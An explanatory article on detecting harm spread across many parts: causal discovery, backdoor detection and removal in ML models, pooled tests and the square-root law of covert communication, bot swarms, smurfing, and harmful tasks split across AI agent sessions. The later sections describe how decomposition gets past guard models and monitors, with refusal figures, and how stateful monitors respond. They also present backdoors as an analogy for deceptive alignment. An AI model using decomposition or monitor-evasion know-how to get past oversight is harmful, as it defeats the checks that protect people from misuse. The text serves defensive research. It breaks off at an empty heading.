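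The usual defence of faithfulness is a proof that, in broad classes of models, exact violations have probability zero if the strengths of the causal links are set at random. That assumption may be reasonable in biology, but it doesn't hold for a system whose designer chose the balance. Small samples also produce apparent violations surprisingly often. But a violation does no harm if the method never runs the misleading test. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives an example in which two linked variables look independent once two others are known. The algorithm still recovers the right graph because it has already identified one of those others as downstream and excludes it from later tests.

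Marx and colleagues propose a weaker assumption, 2-adjacency faithfulness, under which two causally linked variables must be dependent either on their own or once a third variable is known. They adapt an algorithm called Grow and Shrink, which looks for a target's Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes all the others uninformative about the target. The original algorithm adds variables one at a time if they are related to the target given those already added, then drops any that are superfluous. If the target is a valve that opens when exactly one of two fair controllers signals, the original algorithm adds neither controller. The adapted version also tries pairs, so it finds both controllers and keeps them because each is informative once the other is known.

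Finding the group does not show which member is the effect. If the valve is open exactly when one of the two controllers signals, then controller 1 signals exactly when either the valve is open or controller 2 signals, but not both, so the records fit either description. Marx and colleagues can identify the valve as the effect if something else acts on it, such as a power supply that is related to the valve but not to the controllers. Reliable timestamps would also help, as would a single intervention, since forcing the valve open changes neither controller's signal.

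Testing pairs does not help with three-controller parity, where even two controllers together reveal nothing. Lee and colleagues therefore generalise the assumption to k-order faithfulness, which requires every link to show up once the investigator takes at most k further variables into account. Ordinary faithfulness is the case k = 0, the two-controller valve needs k = 1, and three-controller parity needs k = 2. They tested an algorithm built on this assumption on simulated noisy-parity datasets of 100 records each. They scored it on F1, which combines the share of true members found with the share of reported members that are true. The average score was 0.025 for k = 0, 0.050 for k = 1 and 1.000 for k = 2.

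Larger groups also help when single parts have a visible effect but records are scarce. In another of their simulations, the outcome again follows the rule nine times in ten, and the rule is that exactly one of three bits must be 1. The outcome therefore occurs in 30% of cases where a given bit is 1 and in 50% where it is 0. A hundred records are often too few to establish that difference at the 1% significance level the researchers used. Recall, the share of true members found, was 28.33% for k = 0, 77.50% for k = 1 and 100% for k = 2. With 1,000 records, the original Grow and Shrink also found every member.

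The cost rises steeply with group size. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 3.9 million groups of four. The algorithm's running time grows in proportion to at most

n^(k+1) × K^(k+l+1) × N,

where n is the number of variables, N the number of records, K the largest blanket it assembles along the way, and l the most variables it uses at once to try to explain a link away. Larger groups also spread the same records over more combinations of values, which makes each test less reliable. On standard benchmark networks with 5,000 records, raising k and l from 1 to 2 improved the F1 score from 0.78 to 0.82 on one called Alarm, but cut it from 0.52 to 0.31 on Barley, whose variables take more values. With k = 3, the algorithm did not finish on Barley in the time allowed.

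No fixed k is enough for every system, since parity over k + 2 controllers defeats it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely held cryptographic assumption that nobody can efficiently learn a large parity from noisy random records. But someone who can choose the inputs can learn it easily. Without noise, an investigator with 100 suspects can re-run one recorded day 100 times, flipping a different suspect each time. The suspects whose flips change the outcome form the group. With noise, the investigator needs more runs but still doesn't have to search through millions of groups.

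### Detecting a backdoor one input at a time

An AI model can also contain a dependence that ordinary testing misses. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on particular inputs, called triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a tax office that buys a model to screen returns for fraud. The model is right 90% of the time, but it always clears people on the seller's secret list. In theory, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a backdoor can be undetectable, meaning that no efficient test can distinguish the altered model from one without a backdoor.

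That result concerns a defender who has to judge the whole model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who only has to judge one input as it arrives. They define the task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f*, which gives a different answer from f on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
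4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function's complete description. Defence is possible only because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, or see it before choosing f, adding a backdoor to one function would be indistinguishable from removing a backdoor from another.

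With unlimited computing power, the defender can collect the suspect function's answers on a random sample and use them to predict its answer on the input being checked. If ε is small, a modest sample probably contains none of the altered inputs, so the prediction reflects the honest function. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if the majority prediction differs from the function's own answer.

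This works reliably only when ε is small compared with 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of this type can label in every possible way. The VC dimension also governs how many examples a learner needs, so defence is as hard as learning in this setting.

When computing time is limited, an efficient way to learn a class of functions still provides an efficient defence, but defence can also be easier than learning. Christiano and colleagues prove that it is easier for an artificial class of functions, and decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and gives the answer at the leaf the input reaches. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf 20 tests down receives about one input in a million. In an honest tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one input in 1,000 therefore reaches that depth or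 beyond.

Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the honest tree and one at depth b in the altered tree. The trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, which are at least 1/2^(a+b) of all inputs. If the trees disagree on fewer than one input in 2⁴⁰, then a + b is more than 40, so at least one of the leaves is more than 20 questions down. The honest tree's leaf is unlikely to be that deep. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches a very deep leaf, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

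No efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the much broader class of all circuits of reasonable size, given two cryptographic assumptions. The first is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. However, someone with the secret key used to build the function in the proof could easily detect the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest studying defenders who know more about how a model was made, including its training data.

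Inspecting a function's components one by one can also fail. Thomas Read found a logical formula that gives the wrong answer on exactly one input. Each of its gates (the steps that combine two values) receives each possible pair of values at least one time in eight, so no gate does anything unusual on that input. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a component that is almost never active on random inputs, so Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting formulas before inspecting them.

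Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates only when it detects signs of training. The analogy is weakest at the random trigger, because a model that developed such behaviour in training would respond to cues it had learned rather than to randomly chosen ones. A defence that relearns the function could also reproduce the problem, since learning created it.

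### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues take a different approach, which they compare to washing one's hands to remove germs without having to see them. The idea goes back to work on self-correcting programs in the 1980s. Suppose an addition program gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 20 + 30, the user draws a random number, say 17, has the program compute 20 + 17 and 30 − 17, and then has it add the results, 37 and 13. If the three calls fail independently, all of them succeed 61% of the time. The user can repeat this with new random numbers and take the most common answer, which will almost certainly be right after enough rounds, without ever knowing which inputs the program gets wrong.

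The same method works on a model if the correct answers follow a simple enough rule. Suppose they lie close to a linear function of n numerical features. To get a safe answer for one input, the defender picks two other points on a straight line with it, runs the model on both, and extends the line through their answers to the original input. Each of the two points, taken alone, must be distributed like an ordinary input, so that it probably avoids the small share of inputs whose answers the attacker has altered. The defender repeats this with new pairs of points and takes the median of the results.

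The number of questions does not grow with n, and the defender needs no new labelled data, whereas learning the rule from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to n. However, the method's answers are less precise than the model it queries. To guarantee an answer within δ of the right value, it needs a model that is within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For polynomials of degree d, the defender uses d + 1 points on a line, and the error can grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d. This relies on the same fact that lets three shares recover Shamir's code.

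Another version produces a whole clean model for yes-or-no questions about n bits. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities over groups of those bits. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that, in the true rule, every parity with nonzero weight has at least some minimum weight. The defender queries the suspect model to find the parities with substantial weight. An attacker who alters few enough answers cannot change that list. The defender then replaces the model's weights with new ones estimated from trustworthy examples.

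For rules that depend on only log n of the bits, this takes polynomial time, while a standard algorithm for learning them from random examples takes roughly n^(log n) steps. But the supplied model's error rate must be of order 1/n² or lower. A tax model that is wrong 10% of the time would be far too inaccurate unless n were small.

These guarantees hold however the attacker built the model, provided it is accurate on average, which the defender can check on a random sample. They also require the true answers to follow a rule of the right kind and, in these constructions, the inputs to be uniformly distributed. The defender may be unable to check the rule and has to assume that the attacker does not control it. If the true answers have no structure, as with random labels, querying the suspect model saves essentially nothing over training one from scratch.

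The two sets of results also protect against different attackers. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the distribution of inputs but not the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues do the reverse, and their methods need only the model's answers, not its code. But removing a backdoor without detecting it helps little with attribution, because the cleaned answers are essentially the same whether or not the model had one. If tax fraud followed a simple enough rule, the tax office could neutralise the seller's secret list without learning whether it existed.

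## Many small contributions and tests that pool them

In parity and secret sharing, each part is decisive once the others are known. A system can also divide an act among so many parts that each matters very little, whatever the others do. Suppose a valve has 400 controllers, each of which opens it slightly, and the harm grows steadily with the flow. There is no threshold at which one more signal tips the outcome, so the harm has no clear starting point.

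Each controller's setting varies randomly from day to day, independently of the others. We can express a setting as a z-score, the number of standard deviations (the typical size of that variation) by which it exceeds its usual level. One day, something pushes every setting up by 0.2. Single controllers reach a z-score of 0.2 or more on 42% of ordinary days, so no one would notice. But the total moves by 400 × 0.2 = 80, while its ordinary variation is only √400 = 20, because random ups and downs partly cancel. So

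z = 80/20 = 4,

which chance alone would produce on about one day in 32,000.

Taking away one controller's push reduces the total from 80 to 79.8, so the removal test doesn't strictly fail here. But the total varies by 20 from day to day, so an investigator comparing days with and without that push would need about 320,000 days of each to establish the 0.2 difference as firmly.

A pooled test adds up weak evidence from many parts. It can detect the push in a day, but it doesn't reveal which controllers moved. A push of 0.4 to only 200 of them gives the same total. If the investigator then flags every controller whose reading is in the top 5% of its usual range, about 31 will be flagged. Ten of those will not have moved, and about 179 of the 200 that moved will be missed.

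### Detecting a push without locating it

Adding up readings works when many parts move. If only four of the 400 controllers move, each by 5 standard deviations, the total has a z-score of 1, although anyone checking single readings would spot all four. Detection is difficult when few parts move and none moves far. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, give the example of a bioweapon attack that has slightly raised the rate of some symptom in a few districts, before any one district looks alarming.

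Their method builds on a story the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing the whole collection with a score he called higher criticism:

HC(α) = √n × (F(α) − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

Here n is the number of tests and F(α) is the share of them significant at level α. The psychologist's score is about −0.4, and Tukey suggested treating 2 or more as a sign of a real effect. Donoho and Jin calculate the score at every level up to some limit, often 1/2, and use the highest, since the investigator doesn't know in advance which level will show the evidence. A high score is more likely to occur by chance when many levels are searched, so the threshold has to be higher than 2.

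*Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) describes a simulation in which 1,000 of a million readings are shifted up by about 2 standard deviations. About 32 of the unshifted readings exceed 4 by chance, and so do about 25 of the shifted ones. Finding 57 readings where chance predicts 32 gives a score of about 4.4. The paper reports that, over 100 repetitions, the scores with and without the shifted readings were well separated. But more than half of the readings above 4 are unshifted, and about 975 of the shifted readings fall below 4.

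The theory shows how large a shift has to be. Suppose n^(1−β) of the n parts are shifted, with β between 1/2 and 1, and each moves by √(2r log n) standard deviations. Larger values of β mean rarer shifts, and larger values of r mean stronger ones. As n grows, reliable detection is possible if r is above a boundary ρ(β):

ρ(β) = β − 1/2, if β is at most 3/4

ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is more than 3/4.

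Below the boundary, no test does much better than guessing. Above it, higher criticism detects the shifts even if the investigator doesn't know r or β. Checking only the largest reading works equally well when β is at least 3/4, but misses some detectable cases when shifts are more common.

Identifying the shifted parts requires r to be greater than β. Otherwise, any cutoff high enough to exclude most innocent parts also excludes most of the shifted ones. With a million parts and β = 0.6, about 250 are shifted. Detection then requires a shift of more than 1.7 standard deviations, and identification requires more than 4.1. Between those values, an investigator can tell that something pushed the system but not where. Producing a complete list without errors is harder still. Gao and Stoev (2018), in *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions*, prove that no method based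 on a cutoff can do it below a third, higher boundary, even if the cutoff is chosen from the data.

These boundaries describe very large systems, and convergence can be slow. With r = 0.05 and β = 1/2, detection should succeed once there are enough parts. But Donoho and Jin calculate that even with ten billion parts, the expected score at the most informative level is 2.29, which is below the level of about 2.50 that noise alone typically reaches.

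### The square-root law

Pooled tests also limit how much influence can stay hidden. If each of n controllers moves by d, the total has a z-score of d√n. To keep that at or below 2, the total push, n × d, must not exceed 2√n. The limit is 40 for 400 controllers and 400 for 40,000, so a hundred times as many controllers allow only ten times as much hidden influence. Longer observation also makes the push easier to detect. A daily push of 0.1 to each of 400 controllers gives a z-score of 2 after one day and 4 after four days, if each day's variation is independent.

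Researchers in information hiding call this pattern the square-root law. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker considers a suspect who has hidden data in small pieces across a large collection of images. Testing each image separately would produce many false alarms even if the suspect were innocent, so the investigator has to combine the results. Ker tried this on 14,000 photographs. Detection was poor when the hidden data took up 1% of the capacity of 10 images, 0.3% of 100 or 0.1% of 1,000. Under the law, these cases should be about equally hard to detect, because the share multiplied by the square root of the number of images is nearly the same in each. Detection then improved rapidly as the number of images increased. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* reports that experiments with three real methods of hiding data in images also closely matched the law.

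Radio engineers derive a similar limit. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) explains that the total noise power over n observations varies by an amount proportional to √n, so a hidden transmitter can add only about that much power without being detected. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) shows that the limit depends on the noise left after the observer subtracts everything predictable. In their model, halving the variance of that remaining noise halves the amount of information that can stay hidden. Someone investigating the valve could therefore lower the limit by learning to predict the controllers' ordinary behaviour.

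The law assumes that the observer knows the ordinary noise level and that the hider cannot reproduce ordinary behaviour perfectly. Bash and colleagues note that a hider with a complete statistical model of innocent images can hide an amount proportional to n. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* argues that nobody is likely to have such a model of anything as complex as digital media. *Bounds on Covert Capacity with Sub-Exponential Random Slot Selection* (2024) notes that the observer's uncertainty also breaks the law. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking such results "with a pinch of salt" because they don't hold in every reasonable model.

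### Baselines, correlation and direction

The z-score of 4 for the valve depended on an accurate baseline, independent controllers and a push in one known direction. Relaxing these conditions changes the score considerably.

| 400 controllers | z-score of the pooled test |
|---|---|
| All pushed up by 0.2, as before | 4 |
| Same push, but every pair has a correlation of 0.01 | 1.8 |
| Same push, but every pair has a correlation of 0.05 | 0.9 |
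| Half pushed up by 0.2 and half down, readings added | 0 |
| Half pushed up by 0.2 and half down, squared readings added | 0.6 |
| No push, but every baseline is 0.2 too low | 4 |

The false alarm in the last row gets worse with more data. An error of 0.01 per controller is harmless with 400 controllers, but gives a z-score of 4 with 160,000. Ker found the same problem in image analysis. The detector's average error was only 0.00018 of an image's capacity on the main collection, but errors of 0.005 or more were common on some other kinds of picture. If the investigator pools enough of those pictures, false alarms become overwhelming, because a constant error is indistinguishable from a little hidden data in every image. If the investigator knows what kind of pictures they are, calibrating the detector on that kind solves the problem.

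Uncertainty about the size of the noise can also make detection impossible. *BCI-Walls* (2022), which concerns brain signals, gives a formula for the weakest signal that averaging can ever reveal, as a proportion of the noise power:

SNR wall = ρ − 1/ρ,

where ρ is the factor by which the noise level is uncertain. If ρ = 1.05, a signal with less than about 10% of the noise's power stays undetectable however long the observer watches.

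Past data can serve as a baseline. A disease-surveillance method that Donoho and Jin describe gives each district's current case count a p-value of (d + 1)/(T + 1), where T is the number of past counts and d is how many of them were higher. The method doesn't assume a particular noise distribution, but slow drift makes old counts misleading. Drift also affects monitors that pool evidence across an AI agent's sessions. Switching a whole system on and off, by contrast, can supply a fresh baseline.

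The choice of baseline can greatly change the strength of the evidence. Donoho and Jin applied higher criticism to the activity of 3,571 genes in two types of leukaemia. With simulated standard noise as the baseline, the p-value for the difference between the types was about 0.00005. When they instead used the real data, shuffled to erase any difference, the p-value was about 0.01, or 200 times larger.

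Correlated noise doesn't cancel out the way independent noise does. If every pair of controllers has a correlation of 0.01, the z-score from a push of 0.2 can never exceed 2, however many controllers there are. An investigator who wrongly assumes independence will also get more false alarms. With 400 such controllers, an alarm set at a z-score of 3 would go off on about 9% of ordinary days instead of 0.13%. But correlations can help if the investigator knows them. For example, if temperature moves all the controllers together, subtracting its effect leaves less noise. Hall and Jin developed a version of higher criticism that takes advantage of known correlations.

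If the direction of each push is unknown, upward and downward pushes can cancel in the sum. Squaring the readings first prevents this, but detecting pushes of 0.2 with a z-score of 4 then takes about 20,000 controllers instead of 400. Not knowing the direction matters much less when pushes are rare but larger, and Donoho and Jin find the same detection boundary whether or not the direction is known.

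### Networks of coordinated accounts

On social media, correlation between accounts can itself be evidence of coordination. *TeleTwin* (2026) explains that researchers turned from judging single accounts to looking for coordination because sophisticated campaigns mix automated accounts with human-run ones. A common method links accounts whose behaviour is unexpectedly similar, such as those that share the same content or post at nearly the same time. According to *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), studies then typically search the network for clusters using modularity, a measure of how far the links within groups exceed what chance would produce.

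Suppose each of 100,000 accounts independently shares 10 of 1,000 equally popular links. The chance that two particular accounts have five links in common is about 1 in 130 million. But there are about 5 billion pairs, so roughly 38 will match this closely by chance. Twenty accounts that all match one another are much stronger evidence of coordination. Real links are not equally popular, though, and a major news event can make thousands of unconnected people behave alike, so the baseline has to allow for both.

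AI makes the obvious similarities easier to avoid. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. Such a swarm doesn't need to post the identical messages that exposed simpler bots. *TeleTwin* describes a test, BotSim, in which detectors trained on older data lost accuracy against a simulated botnet run by language models. Tools that recognise machine-written text don't fully make up for this, because they classify messages one at a time and are less reliable on short posts in several languages.

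BotSim tested the detection of single accounts on a platform like Twitter, so its result doesn't show that tests for coordination fail equally badly. *TeleTwin* addresses coordination between channels on the messaging service Telegram. It uses a simulation, so researchers know which channels are coordinated and can score a detector's answers.

A swarm that varies its wording may still be detectable from its timing or choice of targets. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents coordinate in patterns similar to those of real campaigns, even without direct human control. Detectors can look for these patterns, but this evidence makes coordination a weaker sign of a human organiser. After finding a cluster, an investigator still needs other evidence, such as payment or login records, to establish who set it up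 and what instructions they gave.

### Payments split to avoid reporting

Money launderers split large sums into smaller payments to avoid detection, a practice investigators call smurfing. If banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, ten people could each deposit $9,500 and send the money on to the same account. A rule that checks each deposit separately would flag none of them, but adding up the transfers into the final account would show a total of $95,000. Each payment, unlike the valve's controllers, leaves an exact record, so the main difficulty is working out which payments belong together.

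Deprez, Baesens and colleagues (2025), in *GARG-AML against Smurfing*, use the transaction network for this. Their method gives each account a single smurfing score based on its second-order network, which includes the accounts it deals with and the accounts those deal with in turn. Two steps are enough to see money leave one account, spread over several others and come back together. They demonstrated the method on two open money-laundering datasets and showed that it can handle large random networks. In cryptocurrency, investigators can also group addresses that jointly fund a transaction, since one owner probably controls them all. *The Dark Art of Financial Disguise in Web3* (2025) describes such techniques and notes that fixed rules produce many false alarms and adapt poorly to new laundering methods.

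High detection rates can hide this weakness. *CyberAId* (2026) describes rule-based systems at electronic-money companies as having detection rates above 95% "in name only", with a limited ability to catch sophisticated splitting. Even a true rate of 95% could leave investigators with many false alarms to check. Suppose 100 of a million accounts are used to launder money, and a system catches 95 of them but also flags 2% of the rest. That produces about 20,000 false alarms, so only about one in 210 flagged accounts is used for laundering. A test for payments and accounts that look suspicious only together must therefore pool them and have a very low false-alarm rate.

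### The harmless torturers

The ten depositors might each say that their own $9,500 made no real difference. The philosopher Derek Parfit examined this kind of excuse with a thought experiment in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the first case, each of a thousand torturers turns one victim's machine up from nothing to agony. In the second, each torturer turns all thousand victims' machines up by one step, too little for any victim to notice. The victims end up in the same pain. According to Sanchez's summary, Parfit thinks the torturers act no less wrongly in the second case, because we should also ask whether an act belongs to a pattern that causes harm overall. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that imperceptible effects matter but thinks probabilistic risk assessment deals with them better than Parfit's account does.

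Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, gives a reply that doesn't depend on whether people can report their pain accurately. A thousand people each decide whether to raise a hand, and a machine causes one victim discomfort at a level equal to the number of hands raised. Level 0 is painless and level 1,000 is horrible, but the victim can't tell neighbouring levels apart. The argument for raising your hand has two premises:

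1. No level is worse for the victim than the level just below it.
2. If nothing but one person's well-being is at stake, an act that is guaranteed not to make that person worse off is permissible.

Elga tests them with a lottery that draws a number from 1 to 1,000. Under option A, the victim gets the level one below the number drawn, and under option B, the level equal to that number. Whatever the draw, B is only one level higher than A, so by the first premise it is no worse. By the second premise, choosing B is permissible.

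But both options give the same chance of every level from 1 to 999. They differ only in that A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of no discomfort, while B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of horrible discomfort. B is therefore worse for the victim, and Elga assumes that it is wrong to choose the worse option when nothing else is at stake. So the two premises cannot both be true. Either some single step does make the victim worse off, or an act can be wrong even though it is guaranteed not to make the victim worse off.

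Elga's argument doesn't show which premise is false, or that raising a hand is always wrong. It also doesn't address a different defence, that an individual act might make a difference but the chance is too small to matter. The owner of one of the 400 controllers could still try that defence, but could not rely only on the fact that nobody would have noticed a push of 0.2.

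## One task divided among AI agents and accounts

The 400 controllers all pushed the valve the same way, so an investigator could add up their readings. This is much harder when each part does a different job. Suppose one AI agent reads the pressure behind the valve, a second works out when the pressure will peak, and a third writes a program that sends a command at a set time. Each works in its own session (one conversation with its own record) under its own account. An orchestrator, which may be a person or a program, has the whole plan and passes results between them. An engineer might request any one of these tasks as part of ordinary work.

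AI companies usually guard against misuse with a monitor, a second model that reads a session and scores how suspicious it looks. If the timing calculation is word for word the same in an honest project and in the plot, a monitor that sees only that session has to give both the same score, so it can't stop the plot without also stopping the honest engineer. A more capable monitor would have the same problem, because the two projects differ only in their other sessions.

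The removal test works better here than with redundant controllers. Without the timing calculation, the third agent has no time to aim for, so the second session counts as a cause. (If the orchestrator would have tried another account after a refusal, the session had a backup, and the problem is preemption again.) But an investigator first has to find the sessions to test, possibly among millions, and anyone trying to prevent the harm has to find them before the last piece is finished.

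### How well division works

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) measured the problem with DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks such as stealing data or tampering with audit records. A language model divided each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average. Three guard models, small models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, then read every subtask on its own and judged about 97% of them benign. If the remaining 3% were spread randomly across the subtasks, about one task in six would still contain a flagged subtask, but the flag would not help anyone find the other five.

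The researchers gave the tasks to seven agents, either whole or divided, and cleared the conversation between subtasks to imitate separate accounts. Six of the agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the whole tasks. When the tasks were divided, the same six refused at least one subtask in only 5.5% to 16.6% of them. These agents fully completed at most 2.8% of the tasks when given them whole, and 42.7% to 68.3% when given them in parts. Most failures on the divided tasks were ordinary mistakes in using the software. A weak model with its safety training removed refused nothing but completed none of the whole tasks, so dividing the work is mainly a way to use a stronger model's abilities.

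Both the small size of the pieces and their separation into different sessions seem to matter. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested the same pieces with nine models and two kinds of harm. The average success rate was 18.7% when the pieces came in a single prompt, 26% when they were spread over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4% when each went to a new agent. Two of the models showed no meaningful rise, and the threshold for success, meeting half of a checklist, was arbitrary.

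### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real operation, which the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Its software used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. The software split each attack into technical tasks that "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", tracked progress, and combined results across sessions.

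Anthropic says it detected the group because the attack was sustained; no single request revealed it. Its investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they found them and notifying organisations. Some of their evidence was visible only across many requests. At its peak, for example, the activity ran at several operations per second, too fast for a person to direct each step. Anthropic uncovered the operation by linking sessions, but too late to prevent the successful intrusions. The company said it was prototyping systems to detect such attacks earlier.

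### Joining sessions as they arrive

A monitor that keeps information from earlier sessions is called stateful. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) is the forerunner of the current work. It scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A standard guard model that read one prompt at a time scored 0.60 on pieces of divided tasks. Training it on similar examples raised its score to 0.76.

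They then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts in a buffer and had a model read them together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large general model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained guard model. Keeping the most suspicious prompts instead of the latest ones makes it harder to hide an attack among harmless questions. Enough harmless questions still increased false alarms, and the method assumes that the provider can trace every prompt to one user.

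Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, avoid that assumption by grouping sessions by content. Their system handles each new request as follows:

1. A standard monitor reads the request and the session so far, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects.
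3. The system compares this list with the centres of its running clusters, which are groups of similar sessions from any account. It adds the session to the nearest cluster and updates the centre, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
4. It stores the session and its score in the cluster, leaving out duplicates.
5. It adds up the k largest scores in the cluster. If the total passes a threshold, and at least k earlier sessions are moderately suspicious in their own right, the request goes to review. A request also goes to review if its own score is high but not high enough for outright refusal.
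6. A second monitor reads the request alongside the most suspicious sessions in the cluster, then allows or refuses it.

Suppose k is 3, the threshold for the total is 1.5, and a session would need 0.8 to reach review alone. Three sessions from three accounts score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. None reaches 0.8, but they total 1.6, so the second monitor reads all three. The total includes only the k largest scores because an average would fall as harmless sessions joined the cluster, and a sum of all scores would eventually send every large harmless cluster to review.

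The system is fast because it compares each request with a limited number of cluster centres instead of every earlier session, and because it rarely calls the second monitor. About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with a standard monitor.

Brown and colleagues knew of no published attack divided among accounts, so they built one for their test. A weaker model acted as orchestrator and gave pieces of hacking exercises to stronger agents. On a set of hard exercises, the weaker model solved none alone and 36.7% to 40.0% with this help. The standard monitor caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of agent attack. The researchers then mixed the attacks into recorded coding and web sessions and compared the two monitors.

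| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Benign conversations refused | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 2.72% | 75.0% |
| 10 | Stateful | 2.35–3.09% | 81.1–87.2% |
| 100 | Standard | 1.47% | 55% |
| 100 | Stateful | 1.47% | 65.8% |
| 100 | Standard | 9.01% | 85.0% |
| 100 | Stateful | 4.30% | 85.0% |

The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. At the heavier traffic level, the measured time to detection fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. Missed attacks count as detected at their end, so part of the gain comes from missing fewer attacks.

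Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as benign traffic grows very large. The table shows the fall in detection more clearly than this narrowing, because its rows for light and heavy traffic use different false-alarm rates. False alarms can also outnumber real cases, as in the search for laundering accounts. In a test stream with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 benign ones, refusing 1.47% of the benign conversations produces about 400 false alarms.

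Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor while able to see all its scores and clusters. They found that pieces of one attack could scatter across neighbouring clusters, which delayed review, so the final version compares each request with several related clusters. Ambiguous old sessions also stayed in the clusters too long and caused false alarms. The monitor unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training) as well, because people who try them reuse variants across accounts. The researchers still expect a determined enough attacker to be able to hide evidence and complete part of a task.

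### Tracking what a user has accumulated

Clustering works when the pieces of a task resemble one another. But the pressure reading, the timing calculation and the command program might fall into three different clusters, none of which would look suspicious. Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, groups sessions by user instead and examines what each one produced.

Experts first list the capabilities that each kind of attack requires. For the valve, the list might be a way to read the pressure, a timing calculation and a program that sends the command. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's output and marks each capability 1 if the session produced it and 0 if it didn't. The detector combines the sessions with a logical OR, so a capability counts once any session has produced it:

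(1, 0, 0) OR (0, 0, 0) OR (0, 1, 0) OR (0, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1)

The detector flags a user when the combined list from that user's sessions covers a chosen fraction of what some attack requires. Harmless sessions and repeats add nothing to the list. Isak and Dressman look at output because a user can give any reason for a request, while a working program is harder to explain away. They compared the detector with two others on 336 scenarios. One assesses each session alone, and the other picks out the user's 20 most suspicious messages and assesses them together.

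| Detector | Attacks caught | Flags that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% | 84.0% |

Most of the gain comes from looking across sessions at all. When half the scenarios were attacks, Magnet caught only about five more than the 20-message detector. Isak and Dressman argue that such a detector is vulnerable because repeated messages can crowd out the rest. When they copied one session 25 times, its detection rate fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. But the 20-message detector had reached 71% with 15 copies, so its rate did not fall steadily. Mixing in harmless sessions made little difference to any of the detectors, although the paper's introduction predicted that it would hurt the 20-message detector.

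Magnet's memory is also a weakness, because a capability never leaves the list. If each of a developer's sessions independently has a 1% chance of producing any given one of the three capabilities, the chance of having all three is about 25% after 100 sessions and 95% after 400. Letting old entries expire would prevent this buildup, but would also help attackers willing to work slowly. The method also covers only attacks that an expert has already broken down into parts.

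An arms-procurement case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows how little can be learned from a list of capabilities. A user asked for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches to buy European goods for customers in Russia. Anthropic found such work hard to identify because each request seemed "individually mundane". The full set would look mundane too, since purchasing clerks do all of these things. This buyer differed from a clerk because briefings described the purchases as a way around European trade controls, which was evidence of intent. Isak and Dressman accept that intent is useful evidence but want to keep it as a separate signal.

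### When to raise the alarm

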